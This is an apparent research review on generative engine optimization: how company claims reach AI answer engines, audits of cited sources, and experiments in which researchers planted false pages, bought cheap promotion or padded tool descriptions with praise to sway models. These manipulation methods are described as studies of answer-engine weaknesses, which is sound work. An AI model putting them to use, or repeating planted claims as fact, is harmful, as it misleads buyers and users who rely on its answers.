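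The size of the damage depends on how the engine searches. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, AutoGEO's loss in the top 20 shrank from 36% to 2%. The drop in the final ten is also less serious than it looks, because every page in the test had started there and a change could only leave it in or knock it out. In 5.8% of cases the page only slipped from tenth place to eleventh. The citation rate, by contrast, could have gone up, but on average it didn't. It also fell, from 77% to 68%, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers.

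The two sets of results for AutoGEO may be compatible. After the rewrite, 58% of its pages were still in the final ten, and answers cited 39% of all its pages. A page that stayed in the final ten therefore had about a 67% chance of being cited, compared with 50% before the rewrite. Some of this increase is probably selection, because the pages that stayed may already have been more relevant. Still, it fits the idea that AutoGEO makes a page less likely to reach the model but more likely to be cited if it does.

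Rewriting the titles, descriptions, headings and markup had nearly the opposite effect, with a large gain at retrieval and a small one at citation. These fields are short and full of the words that people search for. But the test engine gave each of them as much weight as a passage of body text, and a commercial engine may not.

Kim and colleagues then developed a method that treats the stages differently. It puts key names and numbers in the titles and descriptions, and the main claim at the start of the body. This raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, the best result in the paper. But they designed the method after studying the other results and tested it in the same environment, so it's too early to say that it works elsewhere.

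### The chance that an answer cites a page

Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(search used) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

Here, a page is "retrieved" when it reaches the model's context. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web for 42.2% of questions, a search has a 10% chance of retrieving the page, and the answer cites the page 30% of the times it is retrieved.

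| | Search used | Retrieved | Cited if retrieved | Cited overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 0.422 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.27% |
| The rewrite raises the last factor by 40% | 0.422 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.77% |
| The same rewrite also halves retrieval | 0.422 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89% |

A rewrite that shows a 40% improvement in a fixed-context test can therefore leave the company with fewer citations. This happens when retrieval falls by more than 29%, since 1/1.4 is about 0.71. In the test engine, AutoGEO's retrieval fell by more than 29% with BM25 and by far less with the other retriever.

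Only the first of the three inputs was measured. Martinez reports that Schulte and colleagues found no web search in 57.8% of repeated ChatGPT runs, which leaves 42.2%, but they used a small Swiss set of questions. The 10% and the 30% are assumptions. In the engine that Kim and colleagues built, answers cited half of the chosen pages, and using 50% instead of 30% would raise the first result from 1.27% to 2.11%. Applying the 40% here is also an assumption, because Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's share of the answer, not its chance of being cited. If the purchasing manager's question names the vendor, the chance of retrieving the vendor's own page should be much higher than 10%.

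The formula also requires every cited page to have been in the context. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) think this is plausible but hard to check from outside. In the products they examined, the fields that look like lists of retrieved pages behave like citation lists written along with the answer. A company can count its citations, but when a page isn't cited, it usually can't tell whether the engine never found the page or the model read it and cited something else.

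Even measured visibility depends on how appearances are counted. In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells visibility measurement, recorded the sources in Google's AI Overviews 11 to 13 times per query. Websites appeared at least once for 71.7% of the query-website pairs, but in an average single check they appeared for only 19.3%. An agency could report either number to a client. Small samples can also mislead, since a page that appears in none of three checks could still have a true appearance rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

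### Which edits hold up

Relevance and position are the factors with the most consistent support. The largest experiment on them is by Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, who ran 252,000 trials on six language models. They used a factorial design, varying many features in combination to separate the effect of each. According to Martinez, they put two documents in the context and examined which of 18 factors determined the first citation. Relevance to the question and position in the context mattered most. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting by itself did little. Choosing between two documents is much simpler than a real search, but the result about position agrees with what Puerto and colleagues found using up to ten.

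Relevance, meaning how directly a page addresses the question, may influence models more than signs of credibility do. If the question is who holds the encryption keys, a vendor's page that explains this should do better than a polished page about the vendor's commitment to security. Answering questions directly is probably the most useful advice in the literature for both companies and buyers, provided the answers are true.

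Position is harder for a company to control because it depends on the engine's ranking, so ordinary SEO matters more than the early GEO literature suggested. But keyword stuffing, the old trick of repeating search terms, lowered a page's share of the answer in the 2023 experiment and again on Perplexity. The losses from "alimentary routines" show that a page should use the words its readers use, but not that it should repeat them.

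Fixed recipes for rewriting pages have often failed in tests. *E-GEO* (2025) tested rewriting for online shopping, and Martinez reports that ten of its fifteen initial recipes had no effect or made things worse. Prompts that the researchers systematically improved did better, and tended toward the same structure for different kinds of products. One of the paper's prompts is an instruction to give the product's main benefit first, then the needs it meets and its essential specifications, "without exaggeration or unsupported claims." However, shopping was the only area where every method Kim and colleagues tested made a citation less likely. They suggest that product pages often already suit their customers.

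Methods that learn from a model's responses look more promising than fixed recipes, at least once a page has been retrieved. Kong and colleagues found that one such method, CORE, won most rankings on recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok when they gave the chatbots the pages' addresses. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the older null results, which come from small, outdated models.

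The evidence on statistics, quotations and references is mixed. Martinez rates the support for adding concrete, verifiable evidence as moderate to strong. That seems generous for statistics, which moved pages down in all three question-answering areas with GPT-4o-mini. Statistics may help when a reader would want the number but do harm when they only pad the text. An authoritative tone has even weaker support, and Aggarwal and colleagues themselves saw no significant improvement from it.

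### What happens when everyone does it

GEO has been disappointing partly because companies compete for space in the same answer. Their shares add up to 100%, so one can gain share only at another's expense. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this when they rewrote all five pages at once. With added citations, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average, while the top page lost 30.3%. They present this as good news for small publishers, who struggle to reach the top of Google's results, though it could help only those already in the top five.

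If an answer cites five pages, one page can move up the citation order only when another moves down. Puerto and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of pages that used the same rewriting method from one to ten. The average gain per page fell steadily and approached zero when every page had adopted the method. A vendor might still pay for rewriting to avoid falling behind, even if vendors gain nothing as a group.

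Competition to be cited at all is less strictly zero-sum, because an engine can cite more pages, though the number varies by product. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found medians of 36 to 40 citations per answer for Gemini, 19 to 22 for Perplexity and only 5 to 7 for SearchGPT. Readers can also gain if competition pushes companies to publish specific and accurate answers. AutoGEO's developers report that it raised visibility without making the engines' answers less useful, but a useful answer can still repeat a false claim.

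Which sources lose visibility also depends on the question. When a buyer asks for the best backup software, a vendor's page competes mainly with pages about other vendors. When the buyer asks whether a particular vendor encrypts its backups, that vendor's page may compete with a customer's complaint or a news report about a data breach. None of these experiments focused on such questions, but a larger share of the answer for the vendor's page would still leave a smaller share for independent sources.

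## Which company claims reach live AI answers

On a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Perplexity, a company's page has to get through a real search system and compete with everything else on the web about the question. Researchers have studied the outcome through audits, in which they ask the services many questions and count the sources cited, and through publication experiments, in which they put invented information online and check whether it appears in the answers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns what the services retrieve, not what their models learn in training.

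### How often answers cite the company itself

*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) classified 131,512 citations in answers from Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI systems to questions about 66 brands in 12 languages. Of these citations, 17.6% were to websites associated with the brand in question.

The other 82.4% covers every citation that the classifier didn't label as brand-associated, so it isn't the share of independent sources. About three quarters of all citations fell into a catch-all category called "other web", which can include competitors' sites, press releases on finance sites, sponsored articles and company pages that the classifier missed. YouTube, the second most cited domain, also falls outside the brand-associated category, even when a video comes from the brand's own channel. The 17.6%, in turn, can include car dealerships that the brand doesn't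 own. Nobody checked a sample of the labels by hand.

The 17.6% also depends on technical choices. Gemini's citations pass through Google's redirect links, and the original labels identified a company website in only one of about 23,000 citations. A correction raised that to 1,477. The brand-associated share is now 6.4% for Gemini, 16.2% for OpenAI and 20.7% for Perplexity. Perplexity supplied 69% of the citations, so it dominates the total. Żatuchin also withdrew an earlier figure of 14.3%, based on a stricter rule, because the public data lack the list of brand names needed to reproduce it. The data come from Rankfor.AI, which makes brand-monitoring tools and employs Żatuchin.

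Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, sorted sources into brand sites, social platforms and "earned" media, meaning independent publications and review or comparison sites. When asked to rank software for US buyers, OpenAI's search model drew 72.7% of its sources from earned media and 26.7% from brand sites. Google's ordinary results for the same questions were 45.4% earned and 43.7% brand. The models are from 2025, and Martinez cautions that the study was observational and had industry support. The earned category could also include paid content, because the study classified whole domains. An article that Time produced for an advertiser would count as earned if it appeared on time.com.

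*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its data come from Kumar's company, Ranqo, which sells visibility tracking, and contain 149,912 citations from five AI services between March and May 2026. Of these citations, 2.9% led to the tracked brand's own domain, 75.2% to other companies' websites, and 3.8% to technology and business media.

| Audit | Typical question | What counts as a company page | Share of citations |
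|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | The best products of some kind, usually with no brand named | The tracked brand's own domain | 2.9% |
| Żatuchin | A question about a particular brand | A website associated with that brand | 17.6% |
| Chen and Chen | The top ten software products in the US | Any company's official site | 26.7% |
| Kumar | The best products of some kind, usually with no brand named | Any company's site | 78.1% |

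Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define their categories. If an answer about HubSpot cites Salesforce's website, Chen and Chen would count that as a brand page, while Żatuchin would put it in the 82.4%. The remaining gap, 26.7% against 78.1%, may come from how the studies distinguish companies from publishers. Chen and Chen treat the comparison site NerdWallet as earned media, but Kumar's corporate category covers commercial websites in general, including company blogs. Ranked lists, which many vendors use to rank themselves first, made up 21% of Kumar's citations.

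The sources cited also depend on the kind of question. Chen and Chen found that answers to requests to compare products drew mostly on earned media, while answers to people ready to buy drew more on brand sites. The hospital's purchasing manager is asking for one fact about one named vendor. The vendor's own site probably gets more than 17.6% of the citations for such questions, since few other people write about its encryption, but none of the three audits reports results for them separately.

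### Being named and being suggested

A buyer can also ask for suggestions without naming a vendor. In *The Discovery Gap*, Sharma (2026) tested 112 startups from Product Hunt, a site where new products compete for votes. For each startup, three questions named it and seven named only its product category. GPT-4o mini, answering without web search, "recognized" the startups 99.4% of the time but suggested them for only 3.32% of the category questions. Perplexity, which did search the web, recognized them 94.3% of the time and suggested them for 8.29% of the category questions.

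The 99.4% figure barely measures recognition, because Sharma counted any answer that contained the product's name, which would include "I'm not familiar with [product name]." Sharma also points out that products launched in 2025 can't be in the model's training data, so near-perfect recognition of products from a 2025 leaderboard isn't believable.

Only 6 of the 112 startups ever appeared in GPT-4o mini's suggestions, and 31 in Perplexity's. On Perplexity, startups with links from more websites did better (a correlation of 0.32), but a score for GEO features on their own sites did not correlate significantly with success.

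Kumar found a similar pattern by brand size. When the question didn't name a brand, household names appeared in 73% of answers, established mid-sized brands in 44% and niche brands in 11%. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites other research in which AI systems favored global brands over local ones, and incumbents over newcomers with equivalent products.

Some brands appear in answers that cite no page. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes 160 ChatGPT runs on 16 questions relevant to an anonymous organization. Forty of the answers cited nothing. One competitor appeared in 30 of those and another in 28, but the organization appeared in none. The competitors' names may well have come from the model's weights, although the data can't prove it. On a different question, the organization had a page in Bing's top 30, but ChatGPT left it out of all ten answers.

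A small vendor's website probably does little to get an AI answer engine to suggest the vendor. The website matters more once a buyer knows the vendor's name, because the engine can then search for that name.

### Different engines, wordings and days

A claim that reaches one engine's answers may never reach another's. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai put 120 questions to ten services in March 2026, four of them based mainly on the English-language web and six on the Chinese one. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, then compared the services' 20 most cited domains, two services at a time. They used the Jaccard index,

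J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.201, which is roughly what two lists of 20 would give if they had six or seven domains in common. Some services also leaned toward their owners' sites. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of the citations from its assistant Wenxin, almost 14 times their share elsewhere.

Translating a question changes the sources AI services cite more than rewording it does. When Chen and Chen reworded a question, the services often cited many of the same sources, with Jaccard values mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. When they translated it, OpenAI's model cited almost entirely different domains. A vendor's English security page may therefore have little influence on the answer a buyer gets when asking in German.

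Kumar describes brand mentions as mostly stable across repeated runs of the same question, since 77.5% of the combinations of brand, question and engine gave the same result every time. In most of these, the brand never appeared (63.2% of all combinations). Among the combinations in which the brand appeared at least once, it appeared every time in only 39%. ChatGPT and Claude also searched the web only about once a week for each brand in this data, which probably made their answers look more stable than a user would find them.

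### What happened to invented topics

Liu and colleagues tested whether publishing a page causes AI answers to change, which an audit can't show. They published 27 articles on nine public platforms that the ten services already cited often. Nine articles were about an invented concept, nine were about an invented product, and nine argued for an opinion on an established topic. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers, so the researchers could tell whether an answer had used its content or only linked to it.

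| Topic | Services that cited an article within seven days | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a distinctive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers from the day a service first cited an article onward, so they exclude services that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail.

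Answers cited the invented product's articles almost eight times as often as they repeated their distinctive content. A company that counts citations could easily overestimate how many of its claims buyers read.

In a second test, the researchers invented ten more topics and published three posts about each. They counted a topic as a success if at least one of its 210 answers cited a post or included a distinctive detail from one, and nine of the ten met that standard. The typical topic reached about half of the services. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post. That is a high rate for three posts per topic from ordinary accounts, though nothing else on the web competed with them.

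In five comparisons of matching articles, the one on a frequently cited platform always appeared in answers first. In the most extreme case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Companies' own sites still make up a good part of the citations in every audit above. An established vendor's domain usually has more history, more links from other sites and more customers searching for it than a test site does.

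Liu and colleagues also followed the articles over time. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took several days. After day 11, the researchers deleted all the articles, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the concept on day 15, when the test ended. A vendor that removes a false claim from its site can't assume that AI answers will drop it right away.

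Finally, the researchers paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. No service's answers had included those details before the purchase. One purchase is not enough to estimate a success rate, and a technique that nobody else has written about is an especially easy target. The price is more striking, since almost any company could afford it.

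### Data voids

These invented topics were data voids, a concept Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed for search engines. Their 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society describes five ways to exploit them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested all five on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They wrote 56 harmless false stories, published one page for each and waited 25 days. Then they asked each model about each story in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

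An answer counted as a success if it cited the page, used its content or at least listed it as a source. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) were successes, nearly all because they cited the page.

| Type of question | Example | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A surprising claim about a recent event | Why many small aircraft at an air show were red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| An invented term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 33 of 99 (33%) |
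| An outdated term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions" as claims for emotional security | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| A familiar idea under an unfamiliar name | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| A loaded question | Why governments use 5G towers to push people to rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) |

These rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers didn't spread the types evenly across websites. After they adjusted for this and other differences, recent events still did best and loaded questions worst, while the other three types did not differ significantly from the average.

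The website mattered more than the type of question. Pages on a domain more than six years old succeeded in 56% of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google succeeded in 29%, and pages on new sites that they hadn't submitted never succeeded in 135 attempts. The WordPress posts may also have failed because their site lacked history.

GEO had no detectable effect. Forty-six of the pages had features such as statistics, source links and an early summary, and the ten pages without them did about as well. With so few pages, the experiment could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a modest benefit. The researchers had chosen these features because, in a separate analysis of ChatGPT searches, pages with statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved. Those pages may have been more useful in other ways.

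Only 27% of the 149 answers that cited or used a false page included a warning or hedge near the claim. The share was 41% for skeptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. ChatGPT had been more careful before the pages went up, when it denied 17 of the 23 stories the researchers asked it about.

The 31% applies to people who already use the planted term. Someone who asks about "algorithmic sanctuary zones" must have heard the term somewhere, and a general question about office privacy would be much less likely to bring up the page. A company's equivalent of the planted term is its own name, which its customers already know.

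### Three public demonstrations

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Germain describes the best-known demonstration, which took 20 minutes. Germain wrote an article for a personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within a day, but Claude did not. Publishing on a personal website evidently didn't prevent this, but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, so the article had practically no competition.

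The case of the invented smart bracelet, exposed in China in March 2026, is weak evidence for the same reason. A second case in the same Beijing Youth Daily article is more worrying. A little-known brand of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, used small websites to publish baseless claims that it had the top overall score, ahead of the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI platforms then listed it among the ten best baijiu brands. People have written a great deal about baijiu, but they may have written little about which obscure brands belong in the top ten.

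Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions the third case, in which a researcher created a fake deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. All three cases show that false claims can reach AI answers. Estimating how often they do would require data on many attempts, including the failures, which rarely make the news.

### Why a small vendor's security may be a data void

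A search for a large cloud provider's security record finds news reports, researchers' findings, court documents and customer complaints. A search for a vendor with 30 employees may find none of these. If a purchasing manager asks whether the vendor encrypts its backups, the only web page that addresses the question may be the vendor's own. Journalists have no reason to write about the backups, customers can't see them, and any audit report is usually available only on request.

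Vendors can also create the gap unintentionally. If a company gives its encryption a brand name, hardly anyone else will use that name, so a search for it will mostly find the company's marketing. The brand name is like the invented terms in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, except that it refers to a real product.

Even if the vendor's claim were honest, the answer engine would have nothing to compare it with. A breach would change this by giving other people a reason to write about the vendor, but the manager may have bought the software by then.

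The argument is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it on real vendors' security claims. The closest cases come from Guerra and colleagues. A page for an invented startup that claimed to track the efficiency of public spending was cited in eight of nine answers, although the question also mentioned a recent government budget. A page that renamed zero-trust security, the practice of checking every user and device continually, succeeded in five of nine. The page about "dual proof login shielding" failed in all nine, but its site was one of those the researchers hadn't submitted to Google.

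A real vendor's site would usually be older and better linked than that one, so an engine that searches for the vendor by name should find it easily. It is harder to predict how often the answer would repeat the encryption claim and how often it would add that the vendor is the only source. Engines often cited the fake product articles but seldom repeated their details. However, those answers were about whole products, so they could cite an article and leave out its details. It would be much harder to cite the vendor's page in answer to a yes-or-no question about encryption without repeating its claim.

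## How a model weighs a company's claim against other evidence

Suppose ChatGPT searches for information about the vendor's backup encryption, and two pages enter its context. The vendor says on its security page that it encrypts all backups. A former customer says in a forum post that an old backup opened without a key. (Both pages are invented for this example.) The answer depends on how the model weighs the two claims.

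A careful reader would consider whether a page addresses the question, whether its source is in a position to know and usually gets such things right, and what the source gains if readers believe it. The vendor's page directly addresses the question, and the vendor knows the most, but it also has the most to gain. The customer has less to gain but saw only one backup.

Models respond strongly to relevance and have fairly consistent preferences among sources, which mostly follow reputation. They can discount a speaker's claims when told explicitly that the speaker has a stake in them, but they do this poorly with ordinary promotional text. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that put the competing texts directly in the model's context, so it concerns the beliefs models form while answering and is of little use for judging what they learn in training.

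### Relevance, reputation and repetition

Early research by Wan and colleagues (2024) on which evidence sways models examined the relevance and style of the evidence but not its source, as *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) points out. Later work has also found relevance to be one of the two strongest influences on which document a model cites first. This helps a vendor, because its own page is nearly always relevant to a question about it.

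To isolate the source, Schuster and colleagues wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, products and organizations. The tables in a pair agreed on everything except one equally plausible value, such as the location of a headquarters. The researchers attributed them to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and asked 13 open-weight models which value was right. They measured the effect of the sources on each pair as

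SP = Pr(A | sources named) − Pr(A | no sources named)

where A is the value in one of the tables. If a model gives A 50% without sources, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and the other value from a social media user, SP is 10 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Most models also chose a value rather than answering that the question couldn't be settled. When sources were named, nine of the 13 gave that answer a probability below 13%.

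Repetition reversed this ranking. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favored the user, and SP moved by 30 points on average. In the example above, that would cut the agency's value from 60% to 30%. Two tables from two different users moved SP by 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the models still favored the government agency, and SP moved by only 6 points on average. The models apparently responded more to the number of copies than to the number of people who agreed.

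A vendor could produce such copies unintentionally by putting the same sentence on its security page, in its FAQ and in a press release. If all three end up in the model's context, they could outweigh a single report from a more reliable source. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in answer engines, which may remove duplicates. The models tested were also small or old and had to answer without reasoning first. The experiment included no companies, so we don't know where a vendor would rank.

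Models also prefer some real sources over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models texts with the same meaning and varied only the source. Some preferences were sensible, such as picking the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Others were harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its X handle.

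These preferences can outweigh the merits of what a source offers. In live web searches for products, hotels and academic papers, Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as agents. They compared items at the same position in the results where one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted only cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two:

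| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

Some of this preference could be reasonable, because a site's record is evidence about whether its listings are accurate. But the same item also did better when the researchers changed only its label to a preferred site's name. Supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference, which suggests that models fill gaps with what they already associate with the source. Models learn in training which sources to associate with reliability. When a security claim gives few details, they probably favor a famous vendor over an obscure one with equally good encryption.

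A publisher's reputation can also give a text undeserved credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on screenshots of news articles in which only the newspaper's name at the top was changed. In the model analyzed most closely, credibility correlated with professional ratings of the outlets (0.88, though with only eight outlets), and the outlet's identity counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's evidence. A logo or domain name was enough to produce the effect, but a named author was not. An advertiser's article on time.com, or a press release on Morningstar's site, might therefore gain credibility from the publisher's name even though the publisher never checked it.

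### Does a retrieved page carry extra authority?

A model might also trust a claim more because it arrives through a search than because of who made it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested a version of this idea on Claude Opus 5. A tool result is what an agent gets back when it calls a search engine, a database or another tool. The task was to name the color code assigned to an item, choosing from three codes or abstaining. Claude never saw the correct code, and in the main trials the code in its context was wrong. The table shows how often it gave the false code:

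| Where the false code appeared | August 9 | August 13 | August 14, new set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text that the user had announced | | | 60 of 60 |

In the third run, the user announced two records in advance, told Claude to inspect both, and put one in a tool result and the other in plain text. Claude adopted the false code from the plain text at least as often as from the tool result, so a tool result was not necessary. The first two runs look like strong evidence that tool results carry special authority, but the comparison with the assistant's earlier statement may reflect how unconvincing that statement was more than any such authority. Bronder also stresses that the experiment tested a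 single model on one artificial task, and the rate for tool results had halved in four days for no known reason.

It's also hard to call Claude gullible here, because it had one record, no evidence against that record and an instruction to find the answer. An answer engine is in much the same position when the vendor's page is the only one that mentions backups. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a reliable tool for checking the code. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time, but no such tool exists for checking the vendor's backups.

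### When the source has something to sell

The vendor's interest matters because it affects what the vendor would have said if the truth were different. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a formal account of this reasoning. It assumes that a speaker tries to maximize

R = λ · R_L + (1 − λ) · R_S

where R_L is the benefit to the listener, R_S is the benefit to the speaker, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). If λ is 1, a recommendation is good evidence that the product will serve the listener. If λ is 0 and the commission is large, the speaker would recommend almost anything, so the recommendation is worth little. A rational listener works backward from the recommendation to the likely quality of the product.

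The first experiment used short invented scenarios in finance, real estate and medicine. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, discounted recommendations from self-interested speakers roughly as the formula predicts, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. Early reasoning models followed the formula less closely, with correlations of 0.72 or below.

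The results were much weaker with real advertising. Models read 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and its benefit from the deal. The correlation with the rational prediction never exceeded 0.19. One reason may be that every segment was a paid promotion, so incentives varied less than in the scenarios, which alone would lower the correlation. But the fit was better for short transcripts than for long ones, which supports the researchers' explanation that other details distract the models. A vendor's security page is more like the YouTube segments than the scenarios, since it contains plenty of detail and no reminder that the vendor wants the sale.

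Models may also underestimate self-interest. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) finds that models attribute less self-interest and more concern for others to a whistleblower than people do. This finding may not apply to companies, though, and the human ratings aren't necessarily correct.

Experiments in which agents choose between sellers more closely resemble the vendor's case. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reported that editing a software tool's description, without changing the tool, can make models use it considerably more often. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated empty praise from checkable facts. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each chose between two tools for a task. The praise included superlatives such as "world-class", claims of popularity, promises of happy users, and endorsements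 by unnamed "well-known software architects".

All four kinds of praise together raised the tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. The endorsement alone raised it by 24 points for mini and 7 for nano, but the increase for nano was not statistically significant. A specific claim, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

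The models gave the specification no more weight than the seller's claim to be world-class. The agent couldn't verify the specification during the trial, but a careful buyer would still have given it more weight, because a seller takes a greater risk by lying about a number that a customer can test than by calling itself world-class.

Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low, such as 5 megabytes for a 300-megabyte file, praise raised how often nano chose the tool from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Models evidently notice an obvious mismatch with the request more easily than a lack of support for a seller's claims.

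In a less controlled study of five models, Wang found that a sales-heavy description beat a neutral one in 95% of trials with DeepSeek-V3 and 68% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another exploratory test, adding made-up statistics and endorsements to the praise lowered the result by only 2 points, so the false credentials didn't help the seller further but barely hurt it either.

None of these sellers made a security claim, and a model can choose a tool without believing its description. Still, the results suggest that a model may give weight to an empty phrase like "trusted by security leaders."

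### Do instructions to be skeptical help?

The purchasing manager could tell the assistant to be careful with vendors' claims. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of both the benefits and the drawbacks of doing this. Six frontier models performed tasks such as finding the best deal among four real online listings, one of them a scam, while a second model offered advice. Without advice, the models succeeded on 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered this by 41 points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. The researchers then added a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative.

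Other researchers have tried similar instructions, with mixed results:

| Test | Instruction or label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Consider the speaker's intentions and incentives | Highest correlation with the rational prediction rose from 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Schuster and colleagues | Assess credibility and ignore repetition | Weakened the repetition effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking |
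| Khan and colleagues | Disregard the source | Largely ineffective |
| Wang | Warning that some tools are commercial partners | Changed the choices of one model in five, by 12 points |
| Wang | "Sponsored" label on the listing | Cut choices of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four models of five |
| Robinson and colleagues | Warning that advice may be manipulative | Gained 18 points under misleading advice, lost 16 under helpful advice |

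In Wang's study, a label on the particular listing worked better than a general warning, perhaps because it identified the seller whose claims the model should discount. A claim on a vendor's own website usually has no such label, although the domain name makes the vendor's interest fairly obvious.

The last row shows why a blanket warning is a poor solution. If misleading and helpful advice matter equally, the warning improves results on average only when more than about 46% of the advice is misleading (15.6/(15.6 + 18.1) ≈ 0.46). A buyer who asks mostly about prices and features would probably do better without the warning.

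Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the models could often tell the two apart but didn't use this ability when choosing an action. The researchers therefore built a system that splits the task into separate queries. One identifies what the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The system follows the advice only if its trust in the adviser exceeds its estimate of the model's own ability. It gained 36 points under misleading advice, twice as much as the warning, and lost 17 under helpful advice.

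Separating a claim from the vendor's persuasive language could also help a buyer's assistant. But a model can spot a suspicious listing from its price and description, while a security page may read the same whether or not the vendor encrypts its backups. Skepticism can lower the model's confidence in honest and dishonest vendors alike without helping it tell them apart.

### "The company says" and "the company does"

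An answer engine could avoid much of this problem by reporting who made the claim. If a vendor claims to encrypt its backups, "the vendor says it encrypts its backups" is true even if the claim is false. But an engine that summarizes several pages in a few sentences can easily drop "the vendor says" and state the claim as fact.

In the earlier made-up example, about 73% of the vendors that claim to encrypt their backups really do. An engine that writes "the vendor encrypts" about every vendor making the claim will be wrong about 27 times in 100, while one that writes "the vendor says" will be right whenever it reads the page correctly. Writing "says" is better because it lets readers decide how much to trust the claim, but the answer would help a buyer more if it also mentioned that no independent source had confirmed it.

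Citation checks don't catch this error, because a link to the vendor's page would normally count as support for "the vendor encrypts its backups," so all 27 false answers could pass. In 2023, many sentences failed even this check. Martinez reports that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences in Liu and colleagues' study of four answer engines.

To measure lost attribution directly, researchers would compare the source's wording with the answer's and count how often "the company says" disappears. The data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues is a rough substitute. Nearly three quarters of the answers that used or cited a false page had no warning or hedge near the claim. But an attribution isn't quite the same as a hedge, and some of those answers may have named the source.

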